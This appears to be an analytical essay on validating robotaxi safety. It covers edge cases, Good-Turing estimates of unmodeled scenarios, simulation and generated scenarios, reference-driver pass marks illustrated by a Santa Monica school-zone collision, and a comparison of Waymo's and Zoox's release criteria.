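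Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, defines an edge case as anything missing from a system's training data or under-represented in it, however common it is in the world. It may be a new combination of familiar things. For example, a car should make an ordinary stop when a person is resting a hand on a fixed stop sign, but when a road worker is holding a stop sign on a pole, the car must wait until the worker turns it. Koopman argues that such combinations form a "long tail" of events that are each unlikely but so numerous that their total risk remains large. He also complains that companies use the term "edge case" to deflect embarrassing news.

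His definition is useful to engineers because it directs attention to what the system has learned. But it cannot separate unmodeled scenarios from known ones, because he counts any mistake without an equipment fault as an edge case by definition. It also fits some of the failures poorly. The car on the flooded road had detected the water, and the recalled school bus software had given one rule priority over another. A developer might correct either fault without new examples of floods or buses.

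Much of the dispute is therefore about what "edge case" means. If it means a rare event on the road, a stopped school bus is not one, and Tech Brew reports that Waymo's trouble with school buses does not usually count as an edge case for that reason. Koopman would count it because the car made a mistake. Waymo could add that its cars pass such buses wrongly in only a small fraction of encounters, and all three statements can be true. Likewise, a car can have a low overall crash rate and still handle one particular hazard badly.

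Some disagreements are about facts. NHTSA describes a pattern of failures at emergency scenes, while Zoox describes a single event. Both accounts can be true, since NHTSA was writing about the whole industry and Zoox about a recall of 105 vehicles. Waymo's claim that its autumn freeway incidents were "largely isolated" is harder to reconcile with eleven entries in 40 days, after thirteen in the spring. Waymo's cars also still have trouble responding to emergency workers. Rivers reports that the companion recall in November concerned cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, a routine way of directing traffic.

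The other factual question is whether developers can ever prepare for the long tail of rare situations. Ed Olson, chief executive of the autonomous vehicle company May Mobility, agrees with Koopman that collecting every edge case does not work, because new situations keep appearing. He told Tech Brew that systems able to reason about how people behave would need far less data, much as a newly licensed teenager can handle situations no one taught them. Koopman expects robotaxis to depend on remote human help for a long time and thinks an acceptable level of remaining risk is "easily a decade away", if developers can reach it at all.

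## What unmodeled scenarios would mean for coverage arguments

Only one of the thirteen failures compared above probably came from an unmodeled scenario. If gaps in the catalogue had caused most of them, coverage could still have been 100%, because it counts only listed scenarios, however many hazards the list omits.

*Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (2024) distinguishes coverage from completeness. Driving data are complete if they contain every relevant detail of the operational design domain (ODD). A developer can cover everything in the data and still miss a movement of other road users that never occurs in them.

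To judge how much the gaps matter, developers need two terms from the overall risk formula, p_U (the share of encounters that belong to no known type) and r_U (the chance of failure in those encounters). Developers can estimate p_U from driving records.

### The Good-Turing estimate

Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed the method while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War. It uses the types that have turned up exactly once to estimate the chance that the next encounter will be of a new type. The reasoning has four steps:

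1. Record n hazardous encounters and sort them into types. Let f₁ be the number of types that occur exactly once.
2. Take one encounter out of the record at random and check whether its type occurs among the rest.
3. Its type is missing from the rest only if it occurred exactly once in the full record. The chance of picking such an encounter is f₁/n.
4. If conditions stay the same, the next encounter on the road is like the one taken out. The chance that it is of a new type is therefore about f₁/n.

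The same result follows from the probabilities. If type i makes up a share p_i of encounters, the chance that it is absent from the first n encounters and appears in the next is p_i(1 − p_i)ⁿ. The sum over all types is the expected chance that the next encounter is of a new type. The expected number of types that occur exactly once in n + 1 encounters is n + 1 times that sum, because the single occurrence could be in any of n + 1 places. Dividing this number by n + 1 therefore gives the expected chance of a new type exactly. *Forking* (2026) applies this identity to the training of language models. Using n encounters instead of n + 1 makes the estimate slightly too high, but the difference is negligible with thousands of encounters.

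Suppose a developer's cars record 10,000 hazardous encounters, and 50 types occur exactly once. The chance that the next encounter is of a new type is then 50/10,000, or 0.5%. If a car fails in 1% of encounters with new types and in one in a million encounters with known types, new types contribute 0.005 × 0.01, or 50 failures per million encounters, and known types contribute about 1 per million. About 98% of failures would come from new types, even if the developer had tested every known type.

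The method provides only the 0.5% in this example. The 1% failure rate is much harder to establish because the developer has little experience with new types. Even if the car had handled all 50 once-seen types correctly, its true failure rate in such encounters could be as high as about 6% (at 95% confidence). At that rate, new types would contribute about 3 failures per 10,000 encounters, six times as many as in the example.

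The estimate also has to come from driving records, because counting the entries in an unweighted catalogue, such as the one Kusano and colleagues describe, would not show how often new types of scenario arise. Waymo tracks a similar rate for its release decisions but has not published the figures.

### How the choice of types changes the estimate

The estimate depends on how finely the developer divides encounters into types. In its review of 419 simulated collisions, Waymo found 46 in which vehicles left parking spots or driveways "in novel ways". Counting those 46 as a single type adds nothing to f₁, while counting each as its own type adds 46 and raises the estimate by 11 percentage points.

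*Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) measured this effect outside driving, using data from wearable motion sensors. Sorting the data by activity alone gave 14 types. Adding the sensor's tilt raised this to 44, and adding the intensity of movement raised it to 78. With each step, more of the data fell into types with too few examples. In another dataset, divided even more finely, about 95% of the data belonged to types with fewer than five examples.

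Merging types lowers the estimate of p_U without making the car safer. Suppose the developer in the example decides that half of the once-seen types are variants of known ones. The estimate of p_U falls to 0.25%, and new types contribute 2.5 failures per 100,000 encounters. But the car still fails in 1% of the relabeled encounters, which adds another 2.5 per 100,000 to the failures in known types. If the developer keeps using its old failure rate of one in a million for known types, it will underestimate the total risk by about half.

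A related problem is how much data is enough. In *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) used a machine-learning model to sort recordings of German highway traffic into categories, then assumed one more category that makes up one in 1,000 scenarios. With 64 known categories, a developer would need about 3,900 scenarios to be 95% sure of seeing every category, including the new one. With 128, the developer would need about 30,000, because some of the finer categories are rare themselves.

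The exact numbers do not apply to real traffic, because Roßberg and colleagues balanced their data so that left lane changes, right lane changes and staying in lane were about equally common. They also found, more generally, that no reliable measure exists for choosing the right number of categories. Grouping encounters by the response they require is at least a consistent rule, though engineers can still disagree about which responses are the same.

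### Changing conditions and severity

The fourth step of the derivation assumes that the next encounter comes from the same mix as the recorded ones. A move to new cities or onto freeways breaks this assumption. Suppose the developer in the example starts freeway service, which comes to account for a tenth of its hazardous encounters, and 5% of those freeway encounters are of new types. The overall share of new types rises from 0.5% to 0.95%, but this change can't be detected from the old records.

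The method also assumes that encounters are independent. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, point out that one surprise can affect many cars at once, as in a wildfire or on Halloween, when pedestrians wear costumes. Adding 1,500 stops from a single blackout to the example's record would reduce the estimate from 0.5% to 0.43%, even though those stops provide no new evidence about other hazards. A developer should therefore count the blackout as one event.

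The estimate does not account for severity either. Pal and colleagues propose a version that multiplies each type's share by a risk weight, but nobody knows what weight to give an unseen type. By the same reasoning as the original estimate, a developer could instead add up the severity of the encounters whose type appeared only once and divide by n. This would still miss the worst cases, because a hazard that arises once in a million encounters has a 99% chance of being absent from a record of 10,000, however deadly it is.

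### Why fixing rare types may help slowly

When a car fails in a new way, its developer can add the scenario to the catalogue and fix the software. How much this helps depends on how many types of unmodeled scenario remain. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, compared two hypothetical cases. In both, a car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles and the developer drives a billion test miles. The last row of the table applies the Good-Turing estimate to his numbers.

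| | Few types | Many types |
|---|---|---|
| Number of types of surprise | 100 | 100,000 |
| Average distance between surprises of one type | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Types seen in a billion test miles | Nearly all, about ten times each | About 1% |
| Distance between surprises after fixing every type seen | Almost no surprises left | 1.01 million miles |
| Chance that the next surprise is of a new type | Close to 0% | About 99% |

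If surprises come in many types, the developer meets about 1,000 of them, fixes them all and makes the car almost no safer. This example puts numbers on Koopman's heavy-tail argument about rare events. His *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) concludes that driving, failing and fixing may never make such a car acceptably safe.

Ordinary software has had a similar problem. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of large IBM systems in which over 60% of the faults each caused a failure only once in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing one of these improves reliability far less than fixing a fault that appears every five years.

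The heavy-tail argument is strongest if each repair fixes only one type. If every repair also fixed 49 related types, the 100,000 types would behave like 2,000 groups, and a billion miles would reveal about 39% of those groups. Fixing them would increase the distance between surprises to about 1.65 million miles. If each repair fixed 1,000 types, the case with many types would become the case with few. The dispute is therefore partly about how widely repairs generalize. After the Tempe crash, Uber decided to keep an object's tracking history when its label changed, which probably helped in many situations. Koopman is more pessimistic about recent systems, and warns in his 2026 essay on edge cases that retraining may not correct even the behavior it targets.

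A developer can find out how heavy its tail of rare scenarios is by counting how often the same types of surprise recur. If almost every surprise in its records is of a new type, the tail is heavy. No robotaxi company has published such a count. Waymo's repeated collisions with gates and chains show only that some of its failures belong to common types.

### What scenario tests can measure

Zhao and colleagues argue that developers cannot tell from coverage when to stop testing or how much risk remains. They propose measuring the probability that a car fails in a scenario drawn at random from its real operating conditions. A developer could calculate this probability from catalogue tests with the formula for overall risk, provided it knows how often each type of scenario occurs.

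They also compared catalogue testing with random driving as ways to find a fault. Suppose a developer divides its tests equally among 1,000 types of encounter, so each type gets 0.1% of them. A type that makes up one in 100,000 encounters then gets 100 times as many tests as it would in random driving, which makes a fault in it easier to find. But a type that makes up 5% of encounters gets one-fiftieth as many, which makes a fault in only part of that type harder to find. The better method therefore depends on where the faults are.

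This comparison assumes that the listed scenario types cover the whole ODD. If a type is missing from the list, catalogue tests cannot find faults in how it is handled, while random driving has at least a small chance of finding them.

Simulation introduces further uncertainty. Zhao and colleagues suggest checking whether a simulator and the road give similar failure rates. In their invented example, cars have 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). They want 95% confidence that the two rates differ by no more than two percentage points, but the data give only about 83%, so the simulator fails the check. The check becomes much weaker when failures are rare, because a small road sample will usually contain none, and a simulator that omits the hazards that cause them will appear to match it. Similar failure rates can also come from quite different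 failures.

### More road miles

Road driving exposes a car to hazards about as often as they really occur, which makes it the natural source of data for the Good-Turing estimate. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ways to reduce the road testing needed to measure residual risk. They found gaps or other serious shortcomings in every one and concluded that none could fully replace road testing. But they noted that the usual calculation requires an impractical number of miles for highly automated cars.

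If conditions had stayed the same throughout, Waymo's cars would have had about a 93% chance of meeting a hazard that arises once in 100 million miles during their 271 million driverless miles through June 2026, but only a 24% chance of meeting one that arises once in a billion miles. Meeting a hazard once also provides very little evidence about how reliably the car handles it.

Developers can gather some of these miles more cheaply and safely with human drivers. As Koopman, Kane and Black explain in *Missing Rare Events in Autonomous Vehicle Simulation* (2019), simulation lets a developer test its software on events recorded by ordinary cars, but it does not reduce the number of miles needed to come across those events.

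### Generated scenarios

A developer can also simulate rare events instead of waiting for them to happen. In February 2026, Waymo (2026) introduced the Waymo World Model, which generates simulated camera and lidar data that change in response to the car's driving. Waymo adapted it from Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a very large and varied collection of videos, so it can produce scenes that Waymo's fleet has never recorded. Engineers can describe a scene in words or start from dashcam footage. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant and a pedestrian dressed as a *T. rex*.

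Another simulated example is a suburban cul-de-sac under floodwater. Two months later, a Waymo car in San Antonio detected a flooded lane on a 40 mph road and drove into it. Waymo had not reported how its software performed in the simulated flood, or whether it had simulated floods on faster roads. A company that can simulate a hazard has not necessarily tested the relevant version of it or set the right pass mark.

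The harder problem for unmodeled scenarios is deciding what to generate. An engineer who types a prompt has already thought of the hazard. Automated methods can search more widely. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) describes a generator in which one language model proposes scenarios and a second criticizes them. The generator runs the results in simulation, then either varies the cases that revealed a weakness or tries something new. The paper reports that it finds more edge cases and hazards than the methods it was compared with. However, the first model works from written descriptions of the system being tested and its environment, and engineers may have left the same things out of those descriptions as out of the catalogue.

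Testers also need to check generated failures. In *WM-Cov*, Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026) separate the conditions a tester requested, the conditions the simulator produced, and the results that count as valid evidence. A request for a pedestrian crossing on a rainy night might produce a daytime scene with no pedestrian. In their main experiment, 304 of 360 requests produced complete results and 56 produced only partial ones. Even a complete result may repeat an earlier failure or contain one that the simulator caused. They suggest stopping when further runs reveal few new conditions or types of failure and the estimated failure rate is precise enough. At that point, the tester has learned that the generator is producing little that is new, but real roads may still present conditions or failures that it did not generate.

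A simulated world can look realistic and still react incorrectly. In *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026) tested two driving world models, Vista and Epona, and found that the one with better-looking video was worse at following the car's actions. They did not test Waymo's model. Driving world models learn mostly from recorded human driving, so they have few examples of the unusual maneuvers a robotaxi might try. Oefinger and colleagues would accept a model's results as safety evidence only after comparing them with real outcomes, and only within the conditions the model was trained on. That restriction excludes many of the rare events that developers most want to simulate.

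Generated scenarios can reveal a fault in a car, once someone has confirmed that the failure is realistic. They cannot measure p_U, because a generator can produce elephants as often as buses, regardless of how often cars encounter either on real roads. *SPHINX* (2026) warns that retraining on generated scenarios can improve a car's driving in a narrow set of them without correcting the underlying weakness. Koopman expects generated data to help with some unusual combinations but doubts that it will be sufficient.

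### Monitoring for surprises after release

The monitoring that ISO 21448 requires after release can include checking whether the original estimate of residual risk was accurate. For example, a company could calculate the Good-Turing estimate for each city every month. A sudden rise would show that the earlier records no longer represent the conditions its cars face.

Koopman, Kane and Black describe how monitoring could support a safety argument. The developer would promise to respond to near misses before a similar event causes serious harm, without claiming to have found every hazard. This works only if the developer can fix a problem before it recurs. If a repair takes nine days, as it did after the towed pickup collisions, a hazard that arises once in 10 million miles has about a 23% chance of recurring before the repair is finished in a fleet that drives two million miles a week. In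 a fleet ten times as large, the chance is about 92%.

Those figures assume that surprises occur independently. But the two collisions with the towed pickup were two minutes apart, and the San Francisco blackout affected hundreds of cars in one evening. No software fix could have come in time. A company might still limit the damage by stopping its fleet quickly, but only if it notices the problem. Waymo took about two months to learn that one of its cars had damaged a chain in Phoenix.

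### A fallback for situations the car does not understand

The remaining remedy is to build a car that recognizes an unfamiliar situation and does something safe, such as slowing down, stopping or asking for help. This fallback doesn't require anyone to predict the situation, so it can reduce r_U even if p_U stays the same. In the earlier example, a fallback that prevented 90% of failures in new types of scenario would reduce them from 50 to 5 per million encounters.

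Koopman gives an example from his own driving. He saw a person at the side of the road and a dog in the middle, and something seemed odd. He slowed down because he noticed that he did not understand the scene. The dog was standing on its hind legs, straining against a leash he could not see, and driving between the dog and the person would have caught the leash.

Machine-learning systems are bad at recognizing unfamiliar situations because they are falsely confident in them, and remote assistance cannot help a car that does not detect that it needs help. Making the car more sensitive to unfamiliar situations would also cause more false alarms. If it wrongly treated 1% of known hazardous encounters as new, it would mistakenly trigger the fallback about 100 times in the example's 10,000 encounters, compared with at most 50 times for new types.

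The fallback can also be dangerous, as when Cruise's car pulled over with a pedestrian underneath. No single action is safe everywhere, since stopping may be right beside a flood but wrong on a railway crossing. A developer can test whether its car stops safely in many known places, but this does not show that the car will recognize a new situation. To test that, the developer could keep a copy of the released software and run it on every type of hazard the fleet first encounters after the release. The share of these types for which the software neither responds correctly nor triggers a safe fallback would be a direct estimate of r_U, though a rough one with only a few dozen types.

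## What badly handled known scenarios would mean for coverage arguments

In the earlier example, types missing from the catalogue made up 0.5% of hazardous encounters, and the car failed in 1% of them. Suppose instead that those encounters belong to one known type, which the developer has tested and scored at one failure in a million. If the car still fails in 1% of them, the type adds 0.005 × 0.01, or 5 failures per 100,000 hazardous encounters, to the overall risk. The developer's records put its contribution at 5 per billion, 10,000 times too low, even though coverage is 100%.

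With an error this large, 300 varied tests have about a 95% chance of producing at least one failure, provided the tests resemble real driving and the scoring is right. If thousands of tests still miss it, the likely cause is something the tests have in common, such as the pass mark, the simulated traffic or the software version, and running more of the same tests would not help.

### Weights and rankings

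In the formula for overall risk, a wrong share of encounters (p_i) distorts the total even if every test result is right. For example, shares based on Waymo's suburban driving would have understated the risk to pedestrians eight- to ninefold in San Francisco and downtown Phoenix, where its cars encountered far more pedestrians.

Leaving the weights out, as Waymo's collision avoidance program does, is also a problem, because a common scenario then counts no more than a rare one. Suppose a group contains ten scenarios, and the automated driving system (ADS) does better than the simulated human driver in three, worse in one and equally well in six. The group could pass even if the scenario the ADS handles worse accounts for 80% of the group's encounters on real roads.

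Averages of road data can hide the same weakness. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, argue that a single failure rate is rarely adequate for a machine-learning component, because its performance depends on conditions such as rain and darkness. Their method estimates a failure rate for each combination of conditions, weights it by how often that combination occurs, and records how uncertain each estimate is. With the usual settings, the uncertainty is 17% after ten observations and 0.2% after 1,000. They tried the method on software that detects people in street scenes and found weak spots and data gaps that a single failure rate had hidden.

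Developers also use risk estimates to decide what to fix. According to Favarò and colleagues, Waymo rates known risks by likelihood and severity, and sets deadlines for resolving any that remain above "very low". Underestimating a failure rate can therefore keep a problem from getting a deadline, as well as lower the estimate of total risk. In the example, 5 failures per billion encounters might well count as very low, while the true rate probably would not.

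### Simulated drivers and competing rules

A simulation also has to predict what other people will do. If a robotaxi turns into another car's path, the outcome depends partly on the other driver, so a simulated driver who reacts too well can hide the robotaxi's mistake.

This effect can be large. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) presents a model of human drivers and compares it with people in driving simulators. In one test, a car turned right on red into the driver's lane without stopping. Both the people and the model often hit it. When the researchers removed the mechanism that delays the model's change of plan, the model avoided every collision. If a robotaxi made that turn in a simulation where the other drivers had no such delay, the developer would record no collisions.

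Rules can also conflict, and testing them separately may not reveal it. Shinde and colleagues list 21 driving behaviors, each of which must meet requirements for safety, compliance, comfort and efficiency. Compliance covers traffic law and also unwritten norms, such as defensive driving, that are harder to specify. A developer could test all 21 behaviors separately without testing any of the 210 pairs. Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses because a rule against blocking other vehicles overrode the duty to stay stopped. Tests of either rule alone could have missed that fault.

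### The Santa Monica collision

A coverage argument also needs a definition of what counts as passing a scenario. At about 8:30 a.m. on January 23, 2026, an empty Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. Whether the car performed well depends on which human driver it is compared with.

According to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the Waymo car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned left onto 24th Street. Five vehicles were waiting in the oncoming lane for a stop sign. The girl got out of the last one and crossed quickly between it and the Chevrolet Suburban in front. The Waymo car, traveling at 17 mph, braked but struck her near its front right headlight. She had come from its left, so she had already crossed most of its width. She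 fell, then walked to the curb with minor injuries.

NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), which opened a separate investigation, mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. It says the girl ran out from behind a double-parked SUV, but the NTSB later said the SUV was waiting in the queue. NHTSA is examining whether the car exercised "appropriate caution" and obeyed speed limits. Police said she crossed outside a crosswalk and away from the crossing guard, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school*.

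The speed limit at the point of impact was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended about 40 feet earlier. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* infers that the car was probably speeding moments before the crash. This is uncertain because the car had recently turned and may still have been accelerating.

Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed to under 6 mph before contact. Using its own model, Waymo calculated that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph, and said the difference demonstrated its system's safety benefit. The NTSB has not published an impact speed or determined a probable cause. Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA safety adviser, said in Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) that Waymo should release video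 of the incident, including what the girl was doing before she emerged.

In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, Koopman (2026) objects that Waymo's comparison ignores how a driver should behave before the child becomes visible. A careful driver would have slowed down on seeing a school drop-off, where children ordinarily appear between vehicles. He also told Axios that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old drivers but much worse safety records.

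Waymo's figures support the view that approach speed mattered. Braking distance is proportional to the square of speed, so slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes the same distance as stopping from √(17² − 6²), or about 15.9 mph. If the car had approached at 15 mph and braked equally hard from the same point, it would have stopped before reaching her.

The figures also imply that the car began braking only about 0.3 seconds before the modeled human would have, assuming that both braked at 7 m/s². A human driver with the model's slower reflexes would also have stopped in time if approaching at 12 mph when the girl appeared at the same distance. This does not establish that the car was driving carelessly, since it was traveling 8 mph below the speed limit where it hit her. Waymo has not explained why the car was traveling at that speed.

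### How a reference driver sets the pass mark

Waymo's comparison uses a reference-driver model, a simulated human whose performance is the pass mark. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) found that UN Regulation 157 and EU Regulation 2022/1426 also use human driving performance as their baseline for acceptable risk.

Waymo's established model, NIEON, represents a non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict. It responds faster when a danger becomes apparent more suddenly. Waymo can make the test stricter by shortening the response times, and it sets a stricter standard for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than with vehicles. Waymo simulates braking alone, swerving left and swerving right, then uses whichever has the best outcome.

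NIEON is a demanding standard for reactions because it assumes a driver who is always attentive and chooses maneuvers with hindsight, which no human can do. Kusano and colleagues report that in reconstructions of fatal crashes, replacing the responding driver with NIEON reduced serious injury risk by 84%. But NIEON applies only once a conflict has begun, so it sets no standard for how fast a car should approach a school.

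By this method, the Santa Monica crash would probably not count against the ADS. The ADS and the model tie on collisions because both hit the girl. The ADS probably ties or does better on serious injuries, because the model's impact at 14 mph is more likely to count as serious than the ADS's impact at under 6 mph. Waymo counts an impact with a child as serious if the estimated chance of severe injury is at least 1.5%, compared with 10% for other pedestrians.

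The method can also reduce how often engineers test such cases. Kusano and colleagues see little need to include many scenarios in which the reference driver model cannot avoid a collision, since the ADS would have the same outcome. A collision that a slower approach would have prevented could therefore be treated as unavoidable.

In June 2026, Waymo (2026) introduced a newer model called ReD, short for Reference Driver, based on its research with Schumann and colleagues. The published model works in four steps:

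1. It estimates where another vehicle is and how fast it is moving from how large the vehicle appears and how quickly it seems to grow.
2. It predicts several paths the vehicle might take, giving more weight to those that follow traffic rules.
3. It keeps to its current plan until enough evidence builds up that the plan is unsuitable.
4. It then compares a limited number of new plans, balancing collision avoidance and safety margins against progress and smooth driving.

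Waymo says that ReD can anticipate risks and avoid entering a conflict, which would address much of Koopman's objection. The published tests do not show this for a case like Santa Monica, because none includes a pedestrian. They cover three conflicts between two vehicles: a car ahead brakes, an oncoming car crosses into the lane, or a car turns without yielding. The assumption that others will follow the rules could also be a weakness near a school, because a driver who assumes that children will stay out of the road has little reason to slow down.

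A realistic model of human driving also reproduces human failures. When an oncoming car entered the lane and left no clear way around it, the model crashed in 82% of runs, and most human participants crashed too. A robotaxi could match that performance and still be unsafe. To reward caution, a developer would have to start the simulation well before the child appears and let the reference driver choose its own speed. Waymo has released its research code for noncommercial use, so outside researchers could try this.

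*Better Than Whom?* (2026), an essay in the newsletter Changing Lanes, describes drawbacks of holding robotaxis to the stricter standard of a careful professional driver. Professionals differ in how cautious they are, so if nobody defines the standard beforehand, any crash can seem to prove that the car should have been more careful. Companies might also avoid complicated streets, which would leave more trips to human drivers, some of them drunk or distracted. The essay still argues for fixed requirements for extra caution where the danger is obvious, such as in school zones during operating hours.

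That is a sensible compromise, because engineers can write such a requirement into a test. For example, they could fail any car that passes a line of stopped vehicles too fast during school drop-off, whether or not a child appears. Under the scoring method in *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020), a car that breaks a prescriptive rule fails at once, and testers weigh the likelihood and severity of other failures only if it follows those rules.

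### Evidence from an older release

Even with a good pass mark, a test result applies only to the software version tested. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* therefore requires a new readiness decision for every software upgrade. Favarò and colleagues explain that Waymo bases this decision partly on driving data from earlier releases that it considers still relevant. This is reasonable because much of a car's behavior may not have changed, but Waymo can misjudge what has. The release that led to the school bus recall shows how much a change in prediction can affect.

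Developers cannot discard the old data and start again. To show with 95% confidence that a release causes a certain kind of severe crash no more than once in 100 million miles, a developer needs about 300 million miles without one. At two million miles a week, that would take almost three years, and the developer would have replaced the software many times by then. Most road evidence about rare events therefore comes from older software.

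Rerunning the catalogue on each release is the best available substitute. Waymo (2022) reported using its scenario tests this way, and Kusano and colleagues aimed to finish them within several weeks of choosing a candidate release. These tests can still miss a regression, so Waymo can also limit the damage by introducing a release gradually and capping its fleet's mileage.

### What Waymo and Zoox check

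In August, Zoox (2026) published a safety case framework that combines the risks from driving software, the vehicle and operations into an estimated rate of collisions, injuries and deaths, measured in miles per event. Zoox approves a safety-relevant change only if the estimate meets targets based on human crash data. Waymo weighs its twelve criteria together instead of adding up a single total.

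| | Waymo's release criteria (2025) | Zoox's framework (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Check for each release | New readiness review | Updated safety case and road tests with human monitors |
| How often scenarios occur | Reflected in predicted collision rates, but not in collision avoidance tests | Simulation results weighted by fleet driving |
| Pass mark for rare conflicts | Reference-driver model | At least as good as "nominal human drivers" |
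| Review of scoring rules | Several levels of Waymo staff | Not described |
| Check against real outcomes | Monitoring after release | Monitoring and regular comparison with predictions |
| Failure rates by scenario | Not published | Not published |

Zoox's method is more explicit about weights. It also includes mistakes by remote staff, like the one in Austin, where a wrong answer led a Waymo car to pass a school bus. But a single total is only as accurate as the failure rates used to calculate it, and the misjudged type in the example would barely change the total. Zoox acknowledges that a measure based on severity and likelihood does not adequately cover rare conflicts, so it tests those separately. It also tracks near misses and traffic violations.

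Waymo's separate criteria make a bad result harder to overlook when other results are good. One criterion covers traffic law and can include targets for success per encounter, so Waymo may have a target for stopped school buses. However, no criterion takes formal priority over the others, so the people who approve a release must rely heavily on their own judgment.

Specialists at Waymo propose targets, a committee of senior staff reviews them, and the company's Safety Board approves them before each evaluation, which makes it harder to move a pass mark to suit a result. Staff who did not develop the methods write the safety case, and another internal reviewer checks it for bias. But everyone in this process works for Waymo. An outside reviewer with access to the scoring rules would be more likely to question an assumption that the company takes for granted, such as starting the comparison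 only when a child becomes visible. Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* points out that Zoox's framework is not an independent certification either.

Comparing predictions with real outcomes is a broader check, because it can reveal wrong weights or unrealistic simulated traffic even if nobody suspects them, but it requires enough events. Qi Hommes, a Zoox vice president, told Axios that three million miles of driving had given the company "quite a high confidence" in its predictions. That confidence may be fair for collisions, since NHTSA had recorded 123 involving Zoox vehicles in autonomous mode by March, according to The Next Web's *Zoox has shown its safety workings* (2026). Three million miles is too few for deaths, because even driving that far without one would be compatible with a rate of one death per million miles, far worse than human drivers.

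This comparison also cannot correct a bad pass mark. A car could perform exactly as predicted and still drive too fast past a school.

Publishing failure rates by scenario would let outsiders look for such problems. The Next Web notes that Zoox does not publish even its overall estimate or define what it means by "significantly safer" than a human driver. Useful rates would require the number of encounters as well as failures. IIHS, a road safety institute funded by insurers, notes that companies other than Waymo release little or no mileage data, and no national rule requires them to. Companies could also make their published rates look better by merging hard scenarios with easy ones, so a regulator would have to define the scenario types.

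### The reply from overall crash rates

Developers can reply that overall crash rates already capture these errors, because a crash counts whether it came from a wrong weight, a poor pass mark or a scenario nobody had imagined. Waymo compares its crash rates with human benchmarks regardless of who was at fault, so its own judgments about blame do not affect the comparison.

This reply works well for common errors. Suppose a car has one hazardous encounter every 100 miles. The misjudged type in the example would then cause a failure every two million miles, or about one a week in a fleet driving two million miles a week. If those failures were crashes, the company would soon notice them.

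The reply is much weaker for rare, severe events. Suppose a fleet has two crashes per million miles, and a fault adds one fatal crash every 200 million miles. Over the 271 million driverless miles that Waymo had reported by June 2026, the fault would add one or two crashes on average to a total of about 540, with a 26% chance that it had not yet caused any. Many of the crashes in such a total are minor. In 43% of Waymo's reported crashes, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, the change in speed was less than 1 mph.

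Breaking the data down by situation makes the hazard easier to see but leaves few events to count. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* reports that the Santa Monica collision was only the second in federal records in which a Waymo vehicle made contact with a child. The low count is encouraging, but two events are statistically compatible with a long-run average of anywhere from about 0.2 to 7 over the same amount of driving. The count alone therefore can't show whether Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers around children.

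An average can also improve while the car's behavior in one situation gets worse. Fewer rear-end crashes could outweigh more collisions near schools, and illegal passes of school buses do not affect the crash rate unless the car hits someone. Favarò and colleagues call choosing between measuring crash rates and judging behavior in individual events a "false choice" and argue that a developer needs both.
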